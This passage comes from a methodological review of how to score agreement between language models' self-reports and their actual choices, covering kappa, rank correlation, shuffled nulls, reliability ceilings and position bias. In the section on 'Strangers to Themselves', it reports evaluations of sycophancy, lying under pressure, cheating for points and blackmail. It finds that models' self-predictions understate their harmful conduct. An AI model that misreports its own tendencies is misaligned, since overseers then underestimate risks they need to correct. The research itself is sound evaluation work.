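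The matrix also helps only if the two methods are different enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a matrix to compare its new questionnaire with the Big Five Inventory. The model rates itself in both, so a habit of giving high ratings could affect both. The researchers needed the separate behavioural ratings to test whether the self-ratings predicted behaviour.

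### A partly separated design

Gu and colleagues (2025) measured stated and revealed preferences in separate conversations, changing much of the wording and most of the items but keeping the answer format similar. For stated preferences, they asked the model 23 general questions, each a choice between two principles, such as pay according to contribution and equal pay. They asked each question in its original wording and in ten paraphrases, and took the share of the 11 answers that favoured a principle as the stated preference. For revealed preferences, they used 124 concrete scenarios that didn't name the principles, each with two options, and took the share of choices that fitted a principle.

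They compared the two shares in two ways. The simpler is the absolute difference. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *q* is the share favouring a principle in the general questions and *p* is the share in the scenarios, then

KL = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The KL divergence is 0 when the shares are equal. It grows quickly when an answer is common in the scenarios but almost never appeared in response to the general questions. In Gu and colleagues' worked example, a model favours a principle in 9 of 11 general answers and 5 of 10 scenarios. The absolute difference is 0.32, and the KL divergence, with base-10 logarithms, is 0.11.

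The abstract mentions four models, but the study describes three and gives these scores for only two. It omits scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was too often neutral on the general questions. GPT-4.1 had an average absolute difference of 0.371 and an average KL divergence of 0.697, compared with 0.355 and 0.424 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues conclude that context affects GPT-4.1's "internal reasoning" more strongly. But both measures are calculated only from the models' answers, and they differ because KL divergence gives more weight to extreme reversals. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added 0.001 to each denominator, which caps the KL score for each question at 3. One question for GPT-4.1 reached 3, and two of the 23 questions account for about a third of the model's total KL score.

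Each measurement repeats one question format, which leaves several possible explanations for the answers. All 11 versions of the question about pay count "yes" as support for pay by contribution. GPT-4.1 said yes to ten of them, but so would a model that agrees with almost anything. Adding a question such as "Should everyone get the same bonus, whatever they contribute?" would distinguish support for the principle from a habit of agreeing. In the scenarios the study prints, the options also stay in the same order across variants, so a habit of answering "A" could look like a principle. Such habits can make the two measurements agree or disagree, depending on which principle is option A. Both formats also force a neutral model to pick a side.

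Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of scenarios. The researchers changed one detail at a time to find out when a model would switch. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then made a self-driving car swerve to save five pedestrians when this would hit one person, but not when it would hit two. The researchers counted the decision not to swerve as a deviation, although the general question only asked about sacrificing one life. Pooling the two scenarios gives a deviation rate of 50%, even though the model did what it said in the case it was asked about.

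Other pairs of questions differ even more. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario begins "You are Peter" and asks which of two women the model likes. A model could sincerely give different answers, because the first question is about people in general and the second is about the model in the role of Peter. Nottingham also objects to giving the model a human identity in this way. In the scenario about bonuses, the model has to guess why a colleague who contributed less wants equal bonuses, and its guess doesn't show whether it thinks pay should follow contribution.

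### When the surfaces are too far apart

Social psychologists had the same difficulty when comparing people's attitudes with their behaviour. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1934 study in which Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Almost every hotel and restaurant served them, but when he later wrote to ask each one if it would accept Chinese guests, nearly all that replied said no. One later objection was that whoever answered the letter may not have served the couple. A company that interviews one version of a model and then tests another has the same problem.

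Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, proposed a way to check whether an attitude and a behaviour are about the same thing. Both have a target, an action, a context and a time, and a researcher should match all four. This is the correspondence principle, which later work calls the principle of compatibility. For example, a study of whether people enrol (action) in a continuing education course (target) at a local college (context) the next time it runs (time) should ask for their attitude to doing exactly that. Reviewing earlier research, they found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only when at least the target and the action matched.

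*Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, Kraus's meta-analysis of 88 studies, also found higher correlations between attitudes and behaviour when the two measures were equally specific. According to Ajzen and colleagues, Kraus examined eight studies that changed only how well the measures matched, and found that behaviour correlated at 0.54 with people's attitude to the action itself and at 0.13 with their general attitude to its object. A low correlation between a model's stated love of creativity and its choice of one poem over one spreadsheet would therefore be weak evidence that the self-report is empty.

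The correspondence principle also creates a risk for the disjoint-surface test, because the easiest way to match content is to repeat the words. In one study that Ajzen and colleagues cite, people gave their attitude to doing three exercise sessions a week, each lasting 20 minutes or more, over the coming two weeks. When the two weeks were up, they reported whether they had done so, in answer to a question that named the same length and frequency. The correlation was 0.53, but both measures were self-reports in nearly the same words. Kraus found that correlations were generally higher when people reported their own behaviour, so part of the 0.53 may come from the shared method.

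A researcher can avoid this by first writing down the four elements and then composing each prompt from that description, without looking at the other. For a preference for light verse, the result might be:

| Element | In the self-report | In the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A funny four-line rhyme for a leaving card | A limerick for Priya's birthday |
| Action | "How glad would you be to take this on?" | The model writes the limerick or does the other job |
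| Context | A request from a colleague | A job for the office team |
| Time | "Right now" | "This morning" |

Two people who don't know the hypothesis can then judge whether the prompts describe the same kind of work. If they disagree, the examples need to be more alike. A simple program can also list the words the prompts share, and if these include words such as "funny" or "creative", the prompts need to be worded more differently.

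When the self-report is general, the other solution is to measure a wider range of behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues describe a study that compared attitudes to religion with 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single behaviour but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a score that combined all 100. To test a model that says it likes creative work, researchers could likewise offer it choices involving verse, stories, slogans, invented recipes and names for a café. Repeating the same choice about a limerick 100 times would measure that choice more precisely, but it wouldn't cover creative work in general.

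If a study still finds no agreement, the researcher has to work out whether the model lacks a stable preference or the two prompts differ too much on the surface. Running a few versions that differ by one element at a time helps. If ratings and choices agree when both prompts use the same limerick but not when they use different ones, the preference may be for something narrower than light verse. If they agree across different limericks only when both prompts say "funny", the word probably produced the agreement.

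A control with a known answer is also useful. Most commercial models say they won't help write a phishing email (a message designed to steal passwords), and they do refuse when asked. If a test can't detect agreement between what a model says and what it chooses even when one of the two jobs is a phishing email, the researcher should suspect the prompts or the scoring before drawing conclusions about other tasks, such as writing limericks.

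## How agreement is scored and what floor it must exceed

After joining the ratings to the choices, the researcher computes an agreement score and compares it with the floor. The same score can mean different things depending on whether each data point represents a model, a task or a single run.

### Agreement across models, items or conditions

A comparison across models has one data point per model. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests whether the models that describe themselves as wordiest are the ones that human raters find wordiest. A comparison across items stays within one model and has one data point per task, statement or situation. Nahum and colleagues, for example, tested whether a model chooses the tasks it rated highly. A comparison across conditions also stays within one model, but keeps the task the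 same and varies settings such as temperature, seed and system prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues report correlations of this kind.

Suppose ten models all rate light verse at about 90 and data cleaning at about 20, and all of them nearly always choose the verse. Each model's ratings predict its choices across items almost perfectly. But the correlation between ratings and choices for verse across the ten models is close to zero, because the difference between 89 and 91 is mostly noise. The ratings are therefore very useful for predicting what one of these models will choose, but no help in deciding which of the ten to buy.

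*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tests whether self-reports can identify, for example, the most empathetic model. It separately tests whether each model behaves more in line with the statements it agrees with more strongly. Some models did the opposite. A study that plotted all its models and statements on one graph could miss this, because large differences between models can produce an upward trend even when the trend within each model is downward.

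For preferences between tasks, the comparison across items is usually the right one. A company that interviews a model before retiring it wants to know which of several things the model prefers, not whether it prefers them more than other models do. A comparison across conditions shows whether a change in settings moves self-report and behaviour together, which is useful to a company that runs one model under several system prompts.

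### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Percentage agreement is the simplest score. If a researcher offers a model *N* pairs of tasks, and its stated preference matches its choice on *A* of them, then

percentage agreement = 100 × *A* / *N*.

This figure can be high when the two measurements are unrelated. A model that names the creative task nearly every time, and also chooses it nearly every time, will agree with itself on most pairs even if its answer to a particular pair says nothing about its choice there. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If *s* is the share of pairs on which the model states a preference for the creative task, and *c* is the share on which it chooses it, then unrelated answers would be expected to agree on a share

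*p*ₑ = *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*).

With *p*ₒ as the share that actually agrees,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when every answer matches, 0 when agreement equals what the base rates would produce by chance, and negative when agreement is lower than that. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for errors in audio models, uses both scores to compare two sets of labels.

Kappa also falls when the model states a preference more often than it acts on it. If a model names the creative task on 80 of 100 pairs but chooses it on only 50, its statements and choices can match on at most 70 pairs, and kappa can't exceed 0.40. Researchers should therefore report both rates with kappa.

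When the data are ratings and choice rates for a list of tasks, Spearman's rank correlation is a better fit. The researcher ranks the tasks by rating and again by how often the model chose them. If *d* is the difference between a task's two ranks and *n* is the number of tasks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. The formula assumes no two tasks tie. If some do, the researcher gives tied tasks their average rank and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

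For example, a model might rate verse highest, followed by stories, translation, complaints and data cleaning, but choose stories most often, followed by verse, translation, data cleaning and complaints. Four tasks have each moved one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. With only five tasks, a random order would score at least this high 6.7% of the time, because eight of the 120 possible orders give 0.80 or more. With the twelve kinds of task in the earlier design, a correlation of about 0.50 is enough to beat 95% of random orders.

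### Chance given the base rates

Suppose a researcher offers a model 100 pairs, each with one creative task and one routine task. The model states a preference for the creative task on 80 pairs and chooses it on 80. Unrelated answers would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of the pairs, which is 68. The researcher observes 74:

| | Chose creative | Chose routine |
|---|---|---|
| Stated creative | 67 | 13 |
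| Stated routine | 13 | 7 |

Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.19. To find out how often chance alone would produce this much agreement, we can treat the statements as 100 cards, 80 saying "creative" and 20 saying "routine", dealt at random onto the 100 choices. The totals stay fixed, so each extra match on a creative task brings one on a routine task, and the number of matches is always even. Fisher's exact test calculates the chance of each result by counting the possible deals.

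| Matches out of 100 | Kappa | Chance of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.00 | 61% |
| 70 | 0.06 | 36% |
| 72 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 74 | 0.19 | 6.4% |
| 76 | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 78 | 0.31 | 0.4% |

If the researcher sets the accepted risk of a false positive at 5% in advance, the floor is 76 matches, so 74 falls short. Without the correction for base rates, 74% agreement would look like a clear success, because coin tosses would give 50%.

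The model's statements can score above the floor and still predict its choices poorly. Always guessing "creative" would be correct for 80 of the 100 choices, while the statements are correct for 74. The statements carry some information, because the model chose the creative task 84% of the time after naming it and 65% of the time after naming the routine one, but "creative" is the better guess in both cases. With the same totals for statements and choices, the two would have to match on at least 82 pairs, a kappa of 0.44, for the statements to predict choices better than always guessing "creative".

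Some studies use a simpler baseline that assumes every answer is equally likely. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to pick the option that best described each of 23 aspects of their usual behaviour, such as when they ask the user questions. It compared each model's most frequent answer with what the model most often did on 86 everyday tasks. The two matched 50.9% of the time on average, against 33.3% for answers picked at random.

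Individual models ranged from 8 matches out of 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Terra. If every question had three equally likely options, a model would have less than a 5% probability of getting 12 or more matches by chance, and 6 of the 14 models reached 12. That threshold is probably too low. If 90% of models usually do the same thing, and 90% also say they do it, unrelated answers will match more than 80% of the time on that question. A floor based on the actual base rates would be higher than 33.3% wherever most models share both the habit and the self-description.

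The calculation for the 100 pairs also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't when they share tasks. Twelve kinds of task make 66 pairs, and each kind appears in 11 of them, so one accidental high rating for verse can add or remove several matches. Chance agreement then varies more than the table shows, and the floor should be higher. The base rates also depend on how the researcher treats answers that pick neither task. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, leaves them out when it ranks values.

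### Shuffled and simulated data

Shuffling the ratings can account for the fact that many pairs share a kind of task. The researcher randomly reassigns the model's twelve ratings among the twelve kinds of task, works out the implied preference for all 66 pairs, and scores the agreement with the real choices. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the null distribution, which is the distribution of agreement when ratings and choices are unrelated. A 5% floor is the value that only one shuffled result in 20 exceeds. Each shuffle keeps the actual rating values and leaves each kind of task in its 11 pairs, so the researcher needs no formula for how the pairs depend on one another.

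Shuffling matters most for scores that can't be negative. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, points out that such scores come out above zero even when two variables are unrelated, so it compares its own score with the average from 10,000 shuffles rather than with zero. Measures of the gap between stated and revealed preferences have the same problem. Gu and colleagues illustrate theirs with 11 general answers and 10 scenarios. If a model had a 50% chance of favouring a principle in each answer, independently of the others, the two shares would still differ by about 0.17 on average. Part of any gap they report is therefore likely to be sampling noise.

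The gap between self-report and behaviour can also be small when the two are unrelated. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that questionnaire scores and behavioural scores differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Two unrelated sets of scores will differ by about 17 points on average if both centre on 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and by about 33 if both are spread evenly from 0 to 100. So 22.7 points could be better or worse than chance, depending on how widely the scores vary.

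Shuffling can also show that a score doesn't measure individual agreement. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) compared symptom scores derived from people's language with their own questionnaire answers, then shuffled the questionnaires among participants. One measure of agreement fell from 0.49 to between −0.15 and 0.14, as expected when people are matched with strangers' answers. But a measure of whether language and questionnaires organise the symptoms in the same way stayed at exactly 0.33, so it described symptoms in general rather than whether each person's language matched their own answers. A researcher who compares the overall structure of models' ratings and choices could run the same check by swapping the ratings between models.

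Shuffling doesn't remove every false source of agreement. If a model has no preference between the tasks but picks the first option 80% of the time, its answers will match on about 68 of 100 pairs when both prompts list the tasks in the same order. If the creative task comes first in half the pairs, the model will choose it half the time, so the shuffled data will average 50 matches and the 5% floor will be about 60. The model's habit of picking the first option puts it above the floor because shuffling breaks the link between a pair's order in one prompt and its order in the other.

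In that case, the researcher can simulate a model with the measured habit but no preference, score it with the same program, and use the results as the floor. Hung also built a null distribution from simulated data, but used it to test how far scores depend on the instrument, not to assess agreement between statement and choice. The weakness of simulation is that it includes only the habits the researcher thought of.

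### What could be predicted about any AI assistant

Suppose a model says it would never help a user cheat in an exam, and it never does. The agreement is higher than any shuffle would give, but someone who had never used the model could have made the same prediction, because most assistants refuse. If a self-report is meant to give an evaluator information about this model in particular, it should predict the model's behaviour better than a general description of AI assistants does.

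Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 model configurations from six developers. Six were small or medium-sized models. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering). The nine evaluations covered topics such as sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and blackmail. Each evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a particular way in each of a range of situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user insists on a different one.

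The model then had to predict its own rates. Within each model, Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with the measured rates across situations, which they call "conditions". A model that predicted the same rate for every situation scored zero, because its predictions did not rank the situations.

They tried three ways of asking a model about itself from a description of the situation alone:

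- **Direct self-report.** "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action?
- **Value framing.** The prompt names the two values in conflict and asks how often, out of 100 such situations, the model would put one before the other.
- **Paired comparison.** The prompt describes two situations, and the model says in which one it is more likely to take the action.

They also asked the direct question about "capable AI agents in general". In further tests, they gave the model more information, such as its measured rates in other situations or the exact questions from the evaluation. The table gives the average correlation between the answers and the measured behaviour of the model being predicted.

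| Information given | Who the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description, direct question | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description, value framing | The model itself | +0.09 |
| Description, paired comparison | The model itself | +0.22 |
| Description, direct question | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its own rates in other situations | The model itself | +0.19 |
| Exact evaluation questions | The model itself | +0.24 |
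| Exact evaluation questions | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact evaluation questions | Other models about themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | No question asked | +0.53 |

Asking a model directly about itself predicted its behaviour less well than asking the same question about AI agents in general. Even when the model could see the exact questions, asking about itself gave no advantage. The average of other models' self-reports predicted its behaviour better, although averaging several answers also reduces noise. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a fairer comparison, scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and against that of each other model. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so very little in them was specific to the model that gave them.

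The paired comparison had the highest correlation, +0.22, of the three forms that used only a description. This is encouraging for researchers interested in preferences, because most tests of preference already ask for comparisons. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the paired comparison works better because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating number. They think the remaining signal is about AI assistants in general. But their main results include no paired comparison about a generic assistant, so the correlation has no direct control and is harder to interpret.

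The floor is also much harder to exceed in some evaluations than in others. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's behaviour was specific to that model. The share was about 4% for accuracy on exam subjects, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 97% in an evaluation of an airline agent under pressure to break company policy. Failing to beat the generic answer therefore shows little on exam subjects, where models had hardly anything specific to report, and more on the airline task, where the direct self-report correlated at only +0.01 with behaviour. However, each correlation for the airline task rests on just seven situations.

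Asking about the model itself did change the predicted rates. Direct self-reports were 19 percentage points below the measured rates on average, and 42 points below in an evaluation of whether models misuse tools under pressure. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful conduct, predictions about the model itself were 15 points lower than predictions about AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher. An evaluator who trusted the self-reports would therefore underestimate harmful conduct.

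Switching to the generic question doesn't fully solve this. Its answers were only 7 points too low on average, but their typical error was slightly larger than the self-report's, at 27 points compared with 25. On the evaluation of cheating for points, the self-report was nearly right on average, while the generic answer was 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two framings after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory.

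The researchers fixed most of their claims before the final scoring. They divided the situations in each evaluation into two sets, used one to choose the prompts and settings, and wrote down 13 expected outcomes, many with numerical bounds. They then scored the other set once. The claim that questions based on a description were very weak predictors required a correlation with behaviour of no more than +0.17 for direct self-report and no more than +0.26 for any of these question forms. On the eight evaluations that the bounds covered, the correlation was +0.03 for direct self-report and at most +0.22 for the others. The claim that asking about AI in general predicts behaviour as well as self-report does required self-report's advantage to be below 0.05. It was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval up to +0.04.

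Nine of Blandfort and Pawar's 13 expectations held, one held in part and three failed. For example, they expected the small advantage of a model's answers in predicting its own behaviour to be concentrated in two evaluations, but it wasn't. Their comparison of frontier and smaller models was also too imprecise to support the planned claim. Frontier models' direct self-reports were not significantly better (+0.02), but the interval was wide, from −0.12 to +0.17.

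Whether a self-report has to beat the generic answer depends on its purpose. An evaluator who wants to forecast behaviour can ask the generic question or measure a similar model, so a self-report that does no better adds nothing. A company concerned with a model's welfare may still care about a predictable self-report. If every assistant dislikes abusive conversations, says so, and leaves them when it can, each self-report is predictable from the others, but the preference may still be real, just as people's dislike of pain is real and predictable. For welfare, the generic control is more useful for spotting answers that a model has merely learned to give about AI. A researcher would need to combine it with a choice that other models don't all make in the same way.

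The generic control may also be too strict, because the same model answers both questions. When it describes AI agents in general, it may partly be describing itself. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of this in one test, where a model's predictions about another, named model matched its own behaviour better than the other model's.

### The ceiling

Measured agreement also has an upper limit, because measurements contain noise and so have reliabilities below 1. If *r*ₓ is the reliability of the self-report, *r*ᵧ is the reliability of the behaviour and *R* is the correlation between the two without noise, then the correlation that a researcher can expect to measure is

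*r* = *R* × √(*r*ₓ × *r*ᵧ).

Independent noise increases the variance of both measurements but not their covariance, so it shrinks the correlation. Since the true correlation *R* can't exceed 1, the expected measured correlation can't exceed √(*r*ₓ × *r*ᵧ), where *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If both reliabilities are 0.50, this ceiling is 0.50.

The honesty task in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment shows how much this can change the interpretation. Attitudes to honesty correlated at 0.81 between the shared and separate conversations, and behaviour correlated at 0.45. If these are used as reliabilities, the ceiling on the correlation between attitudes and behaviour is √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60. The observed correlation in separate conversations was 0.53, nearly 90% of the ceiling. On this reading, the self-reports predicted almost everything that was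 predictable about the behaviour, and most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 was noise.

The two figures are only stand-ins for reliability. Measuring reliability itself would require repeating the same measurement under the same conditions, with the task in a new conversation both times. These figures compare a conversation that contained the questionnaire with one that didn't, so any effect of the questionnaire on behaviour counts as noise. The method fails for sycophancy, where the behavioural figure of −0.02 would imply that no self-report could predict the behaviour, even if the models behaved very consistently in separate conversations.

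The figures are also averages over 11 models, so the ceiling doesn't apply to any single model. The formula assumes that noise in one measurement is unrelated to noise in the other. But each pair of runs shared a seed, temperature and system prompt. If these shifted both measurements in the same direction, the correlation could exceed the ceiling even if the models had no stable preference.

The meaning of reliability isn't always clear for a language model. In psychology, it usually describes how well a test distinguishes between people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in models, but corrects only the human correlations for noise, on the grounds that a model has no equivalent error at the level of the individual subject. A researcher can still repeat a measurement on a model, but has to say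 what changed between repeats. A rating may barely change when only the seed differs but change a lot when the wording does, so each kind of repeat gives its own ceiling on agreement.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* estimated the highest correlation that self-report could reach with human ratings of behaviour, given how reliable those ratings were. It measured reliability by splitting each model's ratings in half at random and comparing the halves. The reliabilities ran from 0.31 to 0.62, which put the ceilings between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Self-reported wordiness correlated with the ratings at 0.40, or 71% of its ceiling, while the other four traits were far below theirs. Unreliable ratings alone therefore can't explain the low correlations.

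Dividing a correlation by its ceiling also magnifies errors. An observed correlation of 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.25 becomes 0.80, but when measurements are that noisy, both the observed correlation and the ceiling could easily be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar therefore left out every combination of model and evaluation where the behaviour's reliability was below 0.50, regardless of how well any prediction had done.

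### Where to set the floor

These studies share no numerical pass mark for agreement between statement and choice, and they score it differently. Gu and colleagues measure the distance between two shares, Song and colleagues count matching answers, and Kocielnik and colleagues compare correlations with zero and with results from people. The bounds in *Strangers to Themselves* are the closest to a pass mark, because Blandfort and Pawar fixed them in advance and applied them to the relation between self-report and behaviour. But a correlation had to stay under these bounds to support a claim that the relation was weak, and Blandfort and Pawar don't suggest that a model with a correlation above +0.17 has passed a test.

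Other thresholds apply to different comparisons. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* preregistered a correlation of 0.65, but for agreement between the judges of a model's behaviour. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses Landis and Koch's 1977 labels for kappa, under which agreement above 0.61 is "substantial", but applies them to raters looking at the same material. Two people labelling the same sentence should agree much more closely than a stated preference agrees with a choice made in different words about a different limerick. In the example of 100 pairs, "substantial" agreement would require 88 matches, while 76 are enough to rule out chance.

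If the floor is too low, a company may act on noise. It could build a welfare policy around a preference that a second interview would reverse, or replace behavioural tests with a questionnaire that predicts nothing. Testing many models adds to the risk, as does trying several scoring rules. If 12 models have no coupling and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass, and that model may get the most attention. A stricter floor for each model, or a second test of any model that passes, would reduce this risk.

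If the floor is too high, the researcher will dismiss preferences that exist. Suppose the model in the example has a weak coupling that produces 74 matches on average. In a test with 100 pairs, it would reach the floor of 76 only about 39% of the time. Lowering the floor would pass more such models, but also more that have no coupling. More data helps with both problems. With 400 pairs and the same base rates, a 5% floor is about 71% agreement instead of 76%, and the same model would pass more than nine times in ten. A floor can also be impossible to reach, as when a researcher demands a correlation of 0.50 from measurements with a ceiling of 0.45.

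With enough data, almost any coupling will exceed a floor based on chance. At 10,000 pairs, 68.5% agreement would exceed it, even though kappa would be below 0.02. A researcher who plans to use self-reports to predict choices should therefore set a second floor for usefulness, such as the agreement reached by the constant guess or the generic question. In the 100-pair example, the researcher could require 76 matches as evidence that a coupling exists and 82 before relying on the self-reports for prediction.

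The right balance also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer who wrongly believes a model's claim that it wouldn't leak confidential data may skip a test that would have caught the problem. The floor for such claims should therefore be high, and the tendency to understate harmful conduct is a reason to set it even higher. A company might reasonably act on a model's stated preference for ending abusive conversations with agreement barely above chance, or none, if letting the model end them has little downside.

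A result below the floor doesn't show that there is no coupling. The 74 matches in the example are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. To claim that a coupling is absent or negligible, a researcher has to set a threshold for "negligible" in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* comes close to this. Its correlation between self-report and human ratings averaged 0.09 across five traits, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate average correlation.

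## Answers that are not a choice between two options

The scores in the previous section apply only when a model names one option and later picks one, but models often do neither. When asked whether it would rather write a limerick or clean a spreadsheet, a model may reply that it would like both equally, that its choice depends on the deadlines, or that it has no preferences because it is an AI. How a researcher handles these replies can turn low agreement into high agreement.

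### What each answer may mean

| Answer | Example | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal preference | "I'd be equally happy with either." | Indifference, or strong reasons on both sides |
| Depends | "It depends who needs what by when." | Missing context, or a habit of hedging |
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't have preferences." | Training not to express a preference |
| Unusable answer | An essay on limericks that never picks a task | A misread instruction, or an error in the scoring program |
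| Flip with option order | The model picks whichever task comes first | Indifference, or a habit that hides a preference |
| Mixed repetitions | The limerick on seven tries out of ten | A weak preference, noise, or more than one ranking |

Forcing a model to choose between two options turns equal preferences, conditional answers and refusals into an A or a B. Asking only once, with the options in one order, makes a random choice or a habit of answering "A" look like a preference.

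Forcing models to choose can also affect a large share of the data. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) asked ten models, all old by now, whether they agreed with a set of political propositions. When the models weren't told to pick an option, Llama 2 7B gave a valid answer to only 6.5% of the propositions, and even the most compliant models gave no valid answer to about a quarter. Telling the models to pick one substantially changed their responses.

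Stating an equal preference is an answer, unlike refusing to state one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts the statement "I think both sides have real merit" as taking a position, because the assistant presents it as its own view. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) also warns against treating a middle option such as "maybe" as a non-answer, since people who choose it may mean different things.

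A refusal may reflect training more than the absence of a preference. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to measure partisan lean. The model's written answers to all 84 prompts were balanced, but nearly all the internal scores fell on the Republican side of the probe's dividing line. This is weak evidence of a hidden opinion, because the lean never appeared in the text. Earlier forced-choice tests typically found that models leaned left, but the paper suggests this may be an artefact of a format that does not allow balanced answers.

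Equal preference can also mean either indifference or conflict, in which someone has strong reasons for each option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates the two. One way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. If a model is indifferent between a limerick and a translation, giving one task a friendlier client should tip the choice. If it has strong reasons for both, the same change will probably make no difference.

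"Depends" can be the most accurate answer when a question leaves out something important, but some models overuse it. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked models questions about other people's rankings, including some that couldn't be answered from the information supplied. On one type of question, adding a "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the unanswerable cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that option when the information was sufficient.

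The neutrality rate partly measures how readily a model chooses a neutral option. A researcher can check this by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as a limerick and a phishing email, and pairs of nearly identical tasks. If a model answers "depends" equally often for both kinds of pair, its neutral answers carry little information about its preferences.

### Choices that flip with the order of the options

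A model asked to choose between a limerick and a spreadsheet may answer "A" whichever one is labelled A. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into 50–50, and across many models this also made it easier to predict choices the researchers had held back.

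Position seems to matter most when little else distinguishes the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was clearly better. It decided 14% of comparisons when the options involved a trade-off, and 42% when the researchers had designed them to be equally good.

However, a strong position habit can also hide a real preference. This is easiest to calculate in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 when the probability *p* is 50% and positive when it is higher. Suppose a model's preference for the limerick adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, which alone would make the model choose it 73% of the time, and its position habit adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model then picks the limerick 92% of the time when it comes first (1 + 1.5 = 2.5) and 38% of the time when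 it comes second (1 − 1.5 = −0.5).

At temperature 0, this model always takes the most likely token, so it picks the first option in both orders and looks indifferent. Sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 shows the difference between 92% and 38%, and averaging the two log-odds recovers the original +1.

Llama 3.1 70B may prefer its own writing more than its overall choices suggest, because it often chose by position. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided 72% of its choices involving product descriptions it had written itself, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. It chose its own descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where the order made no difference. Those items were only 28% of the set, though, and they may be the ones on which its preference was strongest.

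Recent models still often flip their choice when the two options are swapped. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The second figure is close to the 50% that random answers would produce. When the winner changed, Yazan gave each quality half a win. This stops position from favouring either quality, but it also discards any weaker preference, because each model answered only once in each order.

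### Choices that vary between repetitions

A model's choice can vary even at temperature 0 if the wording changes. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) put each forced choice to eight models in five wordings. All five answers matched on 57% to 69% of items, depending on the model. The study also reports that at least three of the five answers always matched, which is inevitable with only two options. Answers changed most often when the competing values were close in meaning.

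Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a mixed choice rate may arise because a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. The usual explanation is random noise around one ranking. Suppose a model ranks three tasks A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Ordinary noise around a single ranking wouldn't produce such a cycle in the long run.

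A self-report could match one of these rankings and still predict only some of the choices. If the wording determines which ranking the model uses, averaging over many wordings would hide the ranking that matters to a particular user. A researcher should look at the choice rates for each wording before averaging them.

### LitmusValues and the effect of a neutral option

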